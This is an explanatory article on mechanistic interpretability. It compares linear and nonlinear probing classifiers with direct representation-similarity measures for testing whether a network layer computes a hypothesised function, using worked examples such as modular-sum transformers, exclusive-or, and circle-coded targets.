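# Probing classifiers and direct representation comparison as tests of whether a network layer computes a hypothesised function

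## What it means for a layer to compute a function

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, applies a fixed rule and passes on a new list. Training sets these rules by adjusting the network's weights until the outputs are right, but nobody chooses what the intermediate lists represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, therefore often start by guessing what one of the lists represents. For example, they might suspect that a layer in a network trained on arithmetic computes the sum of the two inputs modulo 59, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59.

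Two kinds of procedure test such a guess. One trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the sum from the layer's numbers. The other scores how similar the layer's numbers are to the sums, or to the numbers at other layers, without training a predictor. The interpretation of a good score depends on what "computes" means, and people use the word for at least four different claims.

### Representations and targets

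Write the layers as functions $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_L$. The whole network is the chain $f_L(\cdots f_2(f_1(x)))$, and stopping the chain after layer $l$ gives a vector $h_l(x)$ of $d_l$ numbers, the layer's activations for the input $x$. Now run $n$ inputs through the network and stack the $n$ vectors as rows. The resulting $n \times d_l$ matrix is the representation of those inputs at that layer. (One can stop the chain inside a layer as well, so a single layer may supply many representations.)

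The hypothesised function assigns a value to every input, and its values on the same $n$ inputs are the target. The way these values are represented numerically is called the target's coding. For example, the value 11 of a sum modulo 59 can be coded as the integer 11, as a one-hot vector (a list of 59 numbers with a 1 in the place for 11 and zeros elsewhere), or as one of 59 evenly spaced points on a circle. These codings carry the same information, but a method can succeed with one and fail with another.

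In a literal sense, every layer computes a function, $h_l$. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) treats each layer as computing its own function of the input, and measures how similar two functions are by how close their outputs are on a given set of inputs. This leaves open what counts as close. A layer with 128 activations never outputs the integer 11, so the hypothesis can only be that the layer's function matches the hypothesised one up to some permitted translation between their outputs. Much of the disagreement between methods is about which translations to permit.

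### Four claims under one word

A network small enough to check by hand illustrates the difference between the claims. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and a middle layer of two numbers, $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The hypothesised function is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $u$ | $v$ | $u - 2v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
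| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The value is *decodable* at the middle layer, because $u - 2v$ gives it exactly. The raw inputs also determine the value, but only a nonlinear probe can decode it from them, because no weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ plus a constant gives 0, 1, 1, 0. Decodability therefore depends on the class of probes allowed, and if that class is broad enough, the value is decodable from any layer that preserves all the information in the input.

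A stronger claim is that the value *first becomes decodable* at this layer, which is usually what people want to know when they ask where a network computes something. This is true here for linear probes. If another layer only copied $u$ and $v$, a linear probe could decode exclusive or there too, although that layer would not have helped compute it. The stronger claim also depends on the probe, since a nonlinear probe can already decode exclusive or from the inputs.

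We can also ask whether the value is in a form the next layer can read. The next layer of this network takes a weighted sum of $u$ and $v$, so it could obtain exclusive or with the weights 1 and −2. If only an elaborate probe can recover a value, the next layer may be unable to use it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, argue that a probe meant to answer this question should have the same architecture as the component that reads the value. They describe the result as what the component "could extract", which is an upper bound on what it does extract.

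Whether the network *uses* the value depends on the weights after the middle layer. If the output is $v$ alone, the network outputs whether both inputs are 1 and doesn't use exclusive or, since changing $u$ alone changes $u - 2v$ but not the output. If the output is $u - 2v$, the network outputs exclusive or. The middle layer is identical in the two networks, so any score calculated from its representation and the target must be the same for both. Neither a probe nor a similarity measure can therefore establish on its own that a network uses the value.

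Trained networks show the same gaps. Pimentel and colleagues studied the attention heads of BERT, a language model. These heads combine information from different words. The researchers estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree, and a probe built like an attention head recovered up to 28.0 of them from BERT's representations. But none of BERT's own heads computed attention weights that strongly resembled syntax trees. The heads could therefore extract the syntax, but it remained open whether they do, perhaps with the work spread over several heads.

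Arithmetic gives a sharper case, because the intermediate values are explicit. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) to report one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, with $D$ giving the digit's position. The textbook method divides $N$ by $B^D$, rounds down and takes the remainder modulo $B$. At the position in the network that holds $D$, a linear probe explained 96% of the variance of the quotient $N/B^D$, which makes it tempting to conclude that the network follows the textbook. But a good part of this was already there in networks with untrained weights. And when Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from that place with the same signal from another input, the answer changed only if the other input had a different $D$. A different $N$ or $B$, which would have changed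 the quotient, had no effect at all. The quotient was decodable there, and the output positions did not take it from there. (They confine the conclusion to this one route through the network.)

A probe can decode a quantity from a representation that has little effect on the network's output, and can fail to decode it from one that does affect the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, examined a vision transformer that counts objects in an image and gives its answer from a summary token. By the middle layers, a linear probe read the count from that token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the token with one from a run on a different image changed the answer only in the final layers. The image patches containing objects showed the opposite pattern. In the middle layers, a probe recovered the overall count from them poorly, but copying one patch's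 representation from another run could change the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still writing to the summary token, so later layers overwrite changes made there. They call this interpretation preliminary, and the study covers only one trained model.

A network can also use information to different degrees. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Nesting depth and the distance between brackets were both decodable. Deleting the directions that encode them barely affected accuracy, whereas blocking attention to the bracket due to be closed destroyed it. Further interventions indicated that the same directions help steer that attention, so the network appears to use depth and distance even though it can perform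 the task without them.

Authors differ over which of these claims the word "compute" should cover. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish all the information one can decode from a representation from the information that later computation does decode, and point out that neuroscientists had to learn the same distinction about brains. Darade and Thorat, as their title indicates, do not count a quantity as computed if it is merely represented. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a system implements an algorithm only if one can map the system's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that, roughly, changing a state has the consequences the algorithm predicts. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, rely on similarity alone when they say that a layer computes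 a function. All of these usages are defensible, but researchers often present evidence for the weakest claim as if it supported the strongest.

### A test case: three modular sums

To find out whether a method locates a function correctly, one needs a network in which the right location is not in doubt. Gao and colleagues built one around a chain of three sums. The inputs $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to 58, and

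$$c_1 = (a + b) \bmod 59, \qquad c_2 = (c_1 + b) \bmod 31, \qquad c = (c_2 + b) \bmod 17.$$

For $a = 40$ and $b = 30$, $c_1 = (40 + 30) \bmod 59 = 11$, $c_2 = (11 + 30) \bmod 31 = 10$, and $c = (10 + 30) \bmod 17 = 6$. Without the two inner remainders, the answer would be $(40 + 3 \cdot 30) \bmod 17 = 11$ instead of 6. A network that computes $c$ correctly for every input must therefore somehow account for the reductions modulo 59 and 31, but this does not imply that it represents $c_1$ or $c_2$ themselves anywhere.

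Gao and colleagues used 80% of the $59^2 = 3{,}481$ possible inputs for training and the other 20% for validation. Their network is a transformer with three blocks. Each block has four attention heads, which move information between input positions, followed by a small two-layer network (the MLP), which works on each position separately. The attention heads and the MLP each add their results to a vector of 128 numbers per position, which passes from block to block.

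They trained this architecture in two ways. Model L learned one block at a time:

1. The first block learned to predict the pair $(c_1, b)$ from $(a, b)$, with a temporary linear layer on top to read out the prediction. The pair is necessary because the next sum needs $b$ again.
2. Gao and colleagues then discarded the linear layer, froze the first block and trained the second, on the first block's output, to predict $(c_2, b)$ through a new linear layer.
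3. With both blocks frozen, the third learned to predict $c$.

Model E was trained end to end on inputs $a$ and $b$ and target output $c$, with no training signal about $c_1$ or $c_2$. Both models reached 100% accuracy.

Model L was trained to have $c_1$ at the output of its first block and $c_2$ at the output of its second. The temporary linear layers used in training were in effect probes, as Gao and colleagues remark, so the training ensures that a linear map can read $c_1$ from the first block's output. It does not rule out that $c_1$ is already readable at some point inside the block. Nor does it strictly ensure that the second block works from $c_1$, since $c_1$ and $b$ together determine $a$, and the block could in principle recover $a$ and work from the original inputs. For Model L, we therefore know that $c_1$ and $c_2$ are decodable at these outputs, and readable by a linear map,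 but it is only very plausible that the network uses them. For Model E, we know none of this in advance. It may form $c_1$ and $c_2$ at the ends of its first two blocks, at other places, or in a disguised form, or it may compute $c$ by a route in which they never occur.

Gao and colleagues recorded the same set of representations in both models. Each attention head has six: its queries, keys and values (three linear transformations of the head's input), the match scores between queries and keys, the attention weights derived from those scores, and the head's output. Each block has four heads, which gives 24 representations, plus seven for the block as a whole: its input, the combined output of the heads, the running vector after the heads have added to it, the MLP's hidden layer before and after its nonlinearity, the MLP's output, and the block's output. The total is 31 per block, or 93 across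 the three blocks. The running vector has 128 numbers per position, a head's values have 32, and the MLP's hidden layer has 512. Because the widths differ, one cannot simply subtract one representation from another to measure how far apart they are.

### With and without a hypothesised function

If a researcher has a function to test for, they can search these 93 candidates for it. They fix a target, such as the values of $c_1$, score every candidate against it and look for the best match. The network may not compute the target function. For Model E, $c_1$ is a hypothesis taken from the definition of the task, so the search may correctly find no match.

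Researchers usually use probes for this search. They keep the network's weights fixed, record a representation, fit a small model to predict the target from some of its rows, and test the predictions on the remaining rows. A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. Because the fitting selects whatever helps prediction, a probe can find a value that accounts for a tiny part of a layer's activity. This flexibility also makes the scores hard to interpret. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that low accuracy may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to extract it, and that a powerful probe may reach high accuracy partly through its own computation. They also warn of "leftover" information, which remains from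 earlier processing but which later layers don't use.

Similarity measures compare representations directly, without fitting a predictor to the target. Most of them measure how close each pair of inputs lies in one space and in another, then score the agreement over all pairs. This makes layers of different widths comparable, since each yields a table with one row and one column per input. The target can replace one of the layers, in which case the score is high if inputs with the same $c_1$ lie close together in the representation and inputs with different $c_1$ lie far apart. But the distances depend on the whole representation, so a layer that holds $c_1$ perfectly can score poorly if it also holds much other information. Representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment both work on such tables. So does the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which Gao and colleagues propose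 for this purpose, and it also searches for the best way to match the points of one space with those of the other.

A probe needs a hypothesised function to predict. Gao and colleagues regard having no such function as the more realistic situation, since few networks come with a formula for their intermediate steps and there are endless functions one might try. Without a hypothesis, one can still compare the layers with one another, which for 93 representations means 4,278 pairs, and look for runs of similar layers and the places where the similarity ends. Gao and colleagues hope to learn from this how many distinct functions a network contains and which layers belong to each, though the comparison doesn't identify the functions.

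## Fitting a linear probe for the hypothesised function

Suppose we want to use a linear probe to test whether a layer of Model L or Model E computes $c_1 = (a+b) \bmod 59$. The layer-by-layer procedure below is essentially the one in Alain and Bengio (2016). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* compares probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without affecting it. Language researchers had been fitting similar classifiers since 2015, as Barez and colleagues recount.

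### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs. They should cover the values of the hypothesised function fairly evenly, since otherwise a probe can score well by guessing the common ones. For the modular sums one can take all 3,481 pairs, in which every value of $c_1$ occurs 59 times. Set some inputs aside for testing.
2. Run the network on the inputs once, with its weights fixed, and store the activations. A transformer has a vector for each input position, so one also has to pick a position or join the vectors end to end. Storing saves time: Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through one large network, but could read the stored activations of 6,000 a second from disk.
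3. Code the target, for example as an integer, a class label or a point on a circle.
4. Fit a linear model from the activations to the coded target, using only the training inputs.
5. Score its predictions on the inputs set aside.
6. Repeat this at every layer, with the same inputs, coding and settings.

For a numerical coding, the usual fit is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Let $H$ hold the training activations, one row per input, and let $Y$ hold the coded target, both with their column means subtracted. The probe's weights are

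$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - HW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top Y,$$

and its prediction for an input with activations $h$ is $\hat y = \bar y + \hat W^\top (h - \bar h)$, where bars denote training means. The score is the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain on the test inputs:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|y_i - \hat y_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|y_i - \bar y\|^2}.$$

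A perfect probe has $R^2 = 1$, and always guessing the mean gives 0. On test inputs the score can be negative.

For class labels, the usual fit is softmax regression, also known as multinomial logistic regression. The probe has a weight vector $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$ for each class $j$, and it assigns the probabilities

$$P(j \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_j^\top h + b_j)}{\sum_m \exp(w_m^\top h + b_m)}.$$

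Fitting minimises the average of $-\log P(y_i \mid h_i)$ over the training inputs, usually with a similar penalty. The probe predicts the class with the highest score $w_j^\top h + b_j$, and its accuracy is the fraction of test inputs it classifies correctly. For $c_1$, guessing gives an accuracy of 1/59, or 1.7%.

Both fits are convex problems, so the fitting can't get stuck in a false minimum, as Alain and Bengio point out for softmax. A difference between two layers is therefore unlikely to be an accident of optimisation. Overfitting is a bigger worry. If a layer has at least as many activations as there are training inputs, unpenalised least squares can usually fit any target perfectly, including a random one. For layers with over 400,000 activations, Alain and Bengio kept a random 1,000 for each probe. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026)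 uses a typical recipe for smaller networks. It standardises each activation, sets $\lambda = 1$, and splits 2,000 synthetic inputs into 65% for training, 15% for validation and 20% for testing.

### Linear separability and depth

Alain and Bengio probed for the network's final answer, the class of the object in an image, rather than a hypothesised intermediate value. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error fell after almost every residual block, from 94% after the first of sixteen to 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last.

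This is possible because a layer, although it can't add information about the input, can put the information it receives into a form that a weighted sum can use, as in the exclusive-or network. The last layer of an image classifier is linear, so training pushes the representation just before it towards such a form. The training objective doesn't require the earlier layers to move steadily in that direction, and Alain and Bengio were surprised at how regularly they did.

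### Results on Models L and E

Gao and colleagues regressed each of the three sums on each of the 93 representations and looked for the lowest residual error, where 0 means a perfect prediction.

| | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model L | 0, at the output of block 1 and 21 other places | 0, at the output of block 2 and 21 other places | 0, at the output of block 3 and one other place |
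| Model E | 0.522, in block 2 | 0.93, in block 1 | 0, at the output of block 3 and five other places |

The linear probe passes its check on Model L, scoring perfectly where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are known by construction to be. In Model E, it cannot recover either value well from any representation, and the best layer for $c_2$ comes before the best layer for $c_1$, which is the wrong order. Gao and colleagues remark that Model E does not seem to learn any function of $c_1$ and $c_2$, although a nonlinear probe then recovers both.

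### Locating a function by the change between layers

Perfect scores at 22 of the 93 places do little to show where Model L computes $c_1$, because most of these places only contain a value computed earlier. Block 1's addition to the running vector is still present at the start of block 2. The queries, keys and values of block 2 are linear transformations of that vector, so they match $c_1$ too. They account for twelve of the 21 extra places.

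The algebra is short. If a later representation is $h' = Ah$, and a probe reads the target from it as $w^\top h'$, then

$$w^\top h' = w^\top A h = (A^\top w)^\top h,$$

so a linear probe with the weights $A^\top w$ reads the same thing from $h$. Leaving aside the penalty and the limits of the data, a linear step can preserve the best linear score or lower it, but can never raise it. The final sum $c$ has no later block to inherit it, and it matches at only two places in Model L.

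To locate a computation, one should therefore compare the scores before and after each step and look for the rise. In block 1 of Model L, the perfect matches for $c_1$ are the MLP's hidden layer after its nonlinearity, the MLP's output and the block's output. The same hidden layer before the nonlinearity is not among them. So the rise to a perfect score happens where the MLP sets negative values to zero, which is the sort of step at which it has to happen, given that linear steps can't produce it. This narrows 22 places down to one operation. (Gao and colleagues list only the perfect matches, so $c_1$ may have been nearly decodable a little earlier.)

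The same reasoning works in larger networks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) probes a Llama language model on prompts of the form "a+b=", with both numbers between 1 and 199. At every layer and for every period from 1 to 150, it fits one probe for the sine of the sum and one for the cosine. The probes begin to score well around layer 15, most clearly for periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Separate interventions indicate that the network also moves the two numbers to the final position and starts to add them around this layer.

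A rise in probe accuracy at one position may only mean that attention has copied the value from another position, where an earlier layer computed it, so it is worth probing the other positions too. Sometimes there is no clear rise. In ResNet-50, the largest drop in probe error between neighbouring blocks was from 51% to 41%, and it would be arbitrary to say that the network recognises objects at that point.

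### How target coding can hide a value

A linear probe can also fail because of the numerical form of the target. Imagine a layer with just two activations, which hold $c_1$ exactly, as a point on a circle:

$$h = (\cos\theta, \, \sin\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi \cdot 5 \, c_1}{59}.$$

The circle has frequency 5, so the point goes round five times as $c_1$ runs through its 59 values. Because 59 is prime, all 59 points are distinct, but they don't lie in numerical order. For example, the neighbours of the point for 0 are the points for 12 and 47.

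First code the target as an integer and fit it by least squares, with every value equally frequent. Write $p = 59$ and $k = 5$. The integers from 0 to $p-1$ have a total sum of squares around their mean of $p(p^2-1)/12$. Over the $p$ points, the cosine and the sine each have mean zero and sum of squares $p/2$, and they are uncorrelated. The fit therefore explains a sum of squares of

$$\frac{A^2 + B^2}{p/2}, \qquad A = \sum_{c=0}^{p-1} c \cos\frac{2\pi k c}{p}, \quad B = \sum_{c=0}^{p-1} c \sin\frac{2\pi k c}{p}.$$

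$A$ and $B$ are the real and imaginary parts of $S = \sum_c c\, z^c$, where $z = e^{2\pi i k/p}$. Multiplying $S$ by $z$ moves every term along by one place. Since $z^p = 1$ and the powers of $z$ add up to zero, the result is $zS = S + p$, so $S = p/(z-1)$. The distance between $z$ and 1 is $2\sin(\pi k/p)$, which gives $A^2 + B^2 = p^2 / (4\sin^2(\pi k/p))$. Dividing the explained sum of squares by the total,

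$$R^2 = \frac{p / \left(2\sin^2(\pi k/p)\right)}{p(p^2-1)/12} = \frac{6}{(p^2-1)\sin^2(\pi k/p)} = \frac{6}{(59^2-1)\sin^2(5\pi/59)} \approx 0.025.$$

The fitted predictions form a wave of amplitude 3.8 around the mean of 29, so they all lie between 25 and 33. Rounding them gives the right integer only for $c_1 = 29$. A researcher seeing this score would probably rule the layer out, even though its two activations determine $c_1$.

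Now treat the 59 values as classes and use a softmax probe. Give class $j$ the weights $\beta(\cos\theta_j, \sin\theta_j)$, where $\theta_j = 2\pi \cdot 5j/59$ and $\beta$ is any positive number, and set the constants to zero. The score of class $j$ is then

$$\beta(\cos\theta\cos\theta_j + \sin\theta\sin\theta_j) = \beta\cos\frac{2\pi \cdot 5 \,(c_1 - j)}{59}.$$

This equals $\beta$ when $j = c_1$. It is smaller for any other class, because $5(c_1 - j)$ is then not a multiple of 59. The right class therefore always has the highest score, and the accuracy is 100%. Geometrically, the points are the corners of a regular polygon, so a straight line can separate any corner from the rest. But the margin is thin, since the second-highest score is $0.994\beta$. Neighbouring points on a circle of radius 1 are only 0.11 apart, so moderate noise would mix them up.

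Other codings of the same target give different results again:

| Coding of $c_1$ | Fit | $R^2$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | least squares | 0.025 | 1.7% (after rounding) |
| Circle of frequency 5 | least squares | 1 | 100% (nearest point) |
| Circle of frequency 1 | least squares | 0 | none (always predicts the centre) |
| One-hot vector | least squares | 0.034 | 100% (largest entry) |
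| Class label | softmax | – | 100% |

The one-hot row shows that the choice of score also matters. Least squares gives class $j$ the value $\frac{1}{59} + \frac{2}{59}\cos(\theta - \theta_j)$. This is largest for the right class, so accuracy is perfect, but it reaches only about 0.05 where the target is 1, so $R^2$ is close to zero.

The codings become equivalent only when a layer holds enough circles. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) notes that, for modular addition, the mean-subtracted class indicators span the same $(p - 1)$-dimensional space of functions as the sines and cosines of all frequencies. For $p = 59$, that is 58 dimensions, or 29 circles. A layer with all 29 would let a linear probe predict $c_1$ in any coding, so the formula for the integer's $R^2$ sums to exactly 1 over the 29 frequencies. Frequency 1 contributes 0.61, and most of the others contribute very little.

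If only one coding can be chosen in advance, class labels with softmax are safer. The softmax probe would also succeed if a layer held $c_1$ as a plain number $u$, because the linear scores $2ju - j^2$ would peak at $j = u$, whereas integer regression fails on most circles. However, a classifier needs training examples of every class.

A classifier with a separate class for each number is impractical for some language models, because each number is a single token with a single embedding, the vector that represents the token at the network's input. There is only one vector for 42, so a classifier that has not seen it cannot learn that class. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, avoided this problem by giving every number from 0 to 999 a fixed code made of sines and cosines. Their probe learns two linear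 maps, one for the embeddings and one for the codes, and predicts the number whose transformed code has the largest inner product with the transformed embedding. On numbers left out of training, its accuracy was near-perfect for most of the models they tried. Regression on the integer or its logarithm did worse, and earlier work that relied on regression had suggested that language models represent numbers only imprecisely.

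### Does this explain the failure on Model E?

Networks trained on modular addition tend to use circles. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 and found that its MLP activations contain sines and cosines of the sum at five of the 56 possible frequencies. The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of five terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. This is the softmax construction above with five circles instead of one. All five terms peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere, which widens the margin. Yet by the formula above, integer regression on those five circles would have an $R^2$ of about 0.006.

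So Model E might represent $c_1$ as positions on a few circles, in which case a linear regression on the integer would miss it. Gao and colleagues took their architecture and training protocol from earlier work on modular addition, and they suggest, to explain a different result, that Model E may work with trigonometric functions and not form exact integers until late. They also describe their linear probe as a regression and their nonlinear probe as a classifier. If the linear probe was trained to predict integers, the nonlinear probe may have succeeded partly because its target was coded as classes instead.

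Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, and the reported numbers fit it imperfectly. Gao and colleagues don't state how they coded the targets or define the residual error. If they used integers and the error is $1 - R^2$, clean circles can't produce the 0.522 for $c_1$, because the error would be at most 0.39 with a frequency-1 circle and at least 0.61 without one. The layer would have to hold something else as well, or a noisy version of the frequency-1 circle. The 0.93 for $c_2$ is easier to explain, since a single circle of frequency 3 modulo 31 would leave about that much error, but so would many other things.

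The error might instead be the share of inputs the probe gets wrong. Model L's exact zeros suggest this, because its training ensured that a linear readout could give the right $c_1$, which does not require the integer itself to be a weighted sum of the activations. In that case a clean circle would have given zero error in Model E too, so the explanation holds only if unrelated variation obscures the circles. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports a similar case in an LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network), whose number embeddings had a stronger periodic signal at period 10 than those of a transformer trained on the same data. A linear classifier could still predict $n \bmod 10$ from the LSTM's embeddings only at chance level, because numbers with the same last digit varied too much in the directions that carried the signal.

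The explanation also requires Model E to use few frequencies, and not all networks do. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons on every pair of numbers modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, but together they covered all 11. Integer regression works if a layer holds clean circles at every frequency.

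One could easily test this explanation by refitting the linear probes on Model E, first with $c_1$ as 59 class labels and then with the sine and cosine of $c_1$ at each of the 29 frequencies. High scores at a few frequencies would support the explanation, and failure with both codings would refute it.

### What a success and a failure license

If a linear probe succeeds on held-out inputs, and does clearly worse on arbitrary labels and on an untrained network, we can conclude that a weighted sum of the layer's activations gives the target, in the coding used and for inputs like those tested. The next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums, so it could extract the target too. The probe's score is a lower bound, because a better-fitted linear probe might do better. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* interprets $R^2$ in this way, and *Language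 Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) does the same with probe accuracy. A success doesn't show that this layer computed the target unless the score was lower just before it, and it doesn't show whether the network uses the target.

A failure shows only that this linear fit could not recover the target in this coding, with the data and penalty used. A failure with class labels is more informative than one with integers, because it counts against both lines and circles. But any probe built around a particular form can fail if the code is unexpected. Kadlčík and colleagues' sinusoidal probe did poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, even though the model got fewer than 0.4% of additions and subtractions wrong. After a linear probe fails, it therefore makes sense to try other codings before moving to a more powerful probe. In the circle example, a nonlinear probe would also have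 recovered $c_1$, but its success would have wrongly suggested that the layer holds $c_1$ in a form no linear readout can use.

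## Choosing how powerful the probe should be

A linear probe can fail however one codes the target. Exclusive or, for example, has just two values, so all its codings are equivalent, yet no linear probe can read it from the two raw inputs. Researchers who suspect such a case turn to a nonlinear probe, most often a small MLP. With one hidden layer of $m$ units, it assigns the class probabilities

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big),$$

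and a larger $m$ lets it fit more complicated functions. Researchers disagree about how large $m$ can be before the score describes the probe more than the layer.

### Values that only a nonlinear probe recovers

Gao and colleagues repeated their search of Model E with an MLP, the standard classifier of the scikit-learn library at its default settings, which include 100 hidden units. The linear probe had recovered $c_1$ and $c_2$ nowhere. The MLP predicted $c_1$ perfectly from 16 of the 93 representations and $c_2$ from five, including the output of block 1 in both cases. It predicted the final answer $c$ from ten, against six for the linear probe. From many representations in the third block, however, its accuracy on $c_1$ was only about 1%, where guessing gives 1.7%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the matching layers capture the intended functions and the others don't. (Some of the gain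 may come from the different target coding.)

Language models also hold values that linear methods miss. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. In ten combinations of model and task, such a vector worked even though the model's own output layer could not decode the answer from the activations. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of these. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes similar results in several languages, where nonlinear probes recovered syntax more accurately than comparable linear probes.

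A nonlinear probe can also make a negative result more convincing. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tests whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, keeps spatial relations in the vector for the last token of a text. Linear probes scored poorly, but the relations might still have been encoded nonlinearly. An MLP probe raised the score at one early layer from 0.045 to 0.214, but it did not reach 0.359 at any layer, which is the score of a linear probe given only the words, without their order. The relation therefore seems to have disappeared from that vector.

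*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) fits linear and nonlinear (MLP) probes and treats a large gap in their performance as a sign of nonlinear coding. This assumes that the MLP only decodes what the layer already encodes, rather than computing the function itself.

### A strong probe can do the work itself

An experiment on grammar shows how that assumption can fail. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested whether a probe can tell if a subject and a verb agree in number. They took the two words from different sentences, so the language model, Pythia, never processed them together and can't have computed whether they agree. For each of three sizes of Pythia, they reduced each word's activations to 30 linear-probe scores and trained a second probe on the 60 scores. A linear second probe scored between 0.733 and 0.755, on a scale where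 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that could also multiply two weighted sums scored between 0.901 and 0.955. Pythia's activations supplied the number of each word, and the second probe compared them. This suited Lee and Kondor, who wanted to know which probes can express such a target, but in another study the same gap between probes could easily be mistaken for a discovery about the network.

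If a layer gives different activations for any two different inputs, some function $h^{-1}$ recovers the input from the activations. For any hypothesised function $f$, the probe $g(h) = f(h^{-1}(h))$ then predicts the target perfectly. If the class of probes is broad enough to include $g$, the probe will succeed whether or not the layer computes $f$.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put this in terms of information. Write $T$ for the target, $X$ for the input and $R = h(X)$ for the representation. The mutual information

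$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

is the uncertainty about the target, in bits, minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. By the data-processing inequality, no processing of $X$ can increase it:

$$I(T;\,h(X)) \le I(T;X),$$

with equality if $h$ keeps all inputs distinct. In the modular sums, the uncertainty about $c_1$ is $\log_2 59 = 5.88$ bits, and the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ remove all of it before the first block has done anything. A probe without limits would therefore score 100% from the start of the network up to the point where the network discards something that $c_1$ depends on. Its scores would show where information disappears, but could never show where the network computes $c_1$.

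Pimentel and colleagues accept this and still recommend powerful probes. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(t \mid r)\big],$$

and the better the probe predicts, the tighter the bound. If the question is how much information a representation carries, one should use the best probe available, however complex. They add that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the representation.

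Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that real probes are far from this ideal. For eleven languages, they estimated how much information BERT's vector for a word in a sentence carries about the word's part of speech, and compared this with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's vector should determine the word, so it can't carry less information than fastText's. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the languages, even though they trained 50 deep MLPs for each estimate and kept the best. In Turkish, for example, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They blame the limited training data, and conclude that the field needs a definition of how easy information is to extract.

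### Does the objection apply to Model E?

The perfect scores on Model E could be misleading, because the MLP might have memorised the labels or computed the sums from $a$ and $b$.

Memorising looks unlikely, although the probe is large enough for it, with about 18,900 adjustable numbers when it reads a single 128-number vector. Gao and colleagues don't state whether they scored the probe on held-out inputs, but the scores of 1% suggest that they did. Always guessing the same value gives 1.7% over all 3,481 inputs, and a classifier should normally do at least that well on its own training data.

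The scores in the third block only partly address the other worry. They show that this MLP doesn't recover $c_1$ everywhere, but a network that only has to output $c$ may have discarded $a$ and $b by then, and even the most powerful probe would then fail. A failure counts against the objection only if it occurs where $a$ and $b$ are certainly still present. The obvious place to test this is the start of block 1, with the vectors for $a$ and $b$ joined end to end, because each position holds only one of the two numbers before attention mixes them. Gao and colleagues report neither a score for this test nor a control task.

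The MLP probe already finds $c_2$ at the output of block 1, although $c_2$ would be ready only after block 2 if Model E followed the formula one block at a time. Model E may have computed $c_2$ early, or the probe may read $c_1$ and $b$ from that output and do the second sum itself.

The MLP probably didn't do the whole computation, because modular addition is difficult to learn from raw inputs. Gao and colleagues trained their transformers for 26,000 passes through the data, while scikit-learn's default stops after 200. More plausibly, Model E had put the sums into a form from which a small network could finish the computation. That would still be a finding about Model E, but a weaker one than that it computes $c_1$ and $c_2$.

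### Probing has a direction

A more powerful probe can't recover a target that the layer doesn't determine. Gao and colleagues motivate nonlinear probes with a target $t = \sin x$ and a layer that outputs $h = \sin^2 x$, pointing out that a linear map misses the close relationship between the two. But a nonlinear probe can't recover $t$ from $h$ either, because $h$ doesn't determine the sign of $t$.

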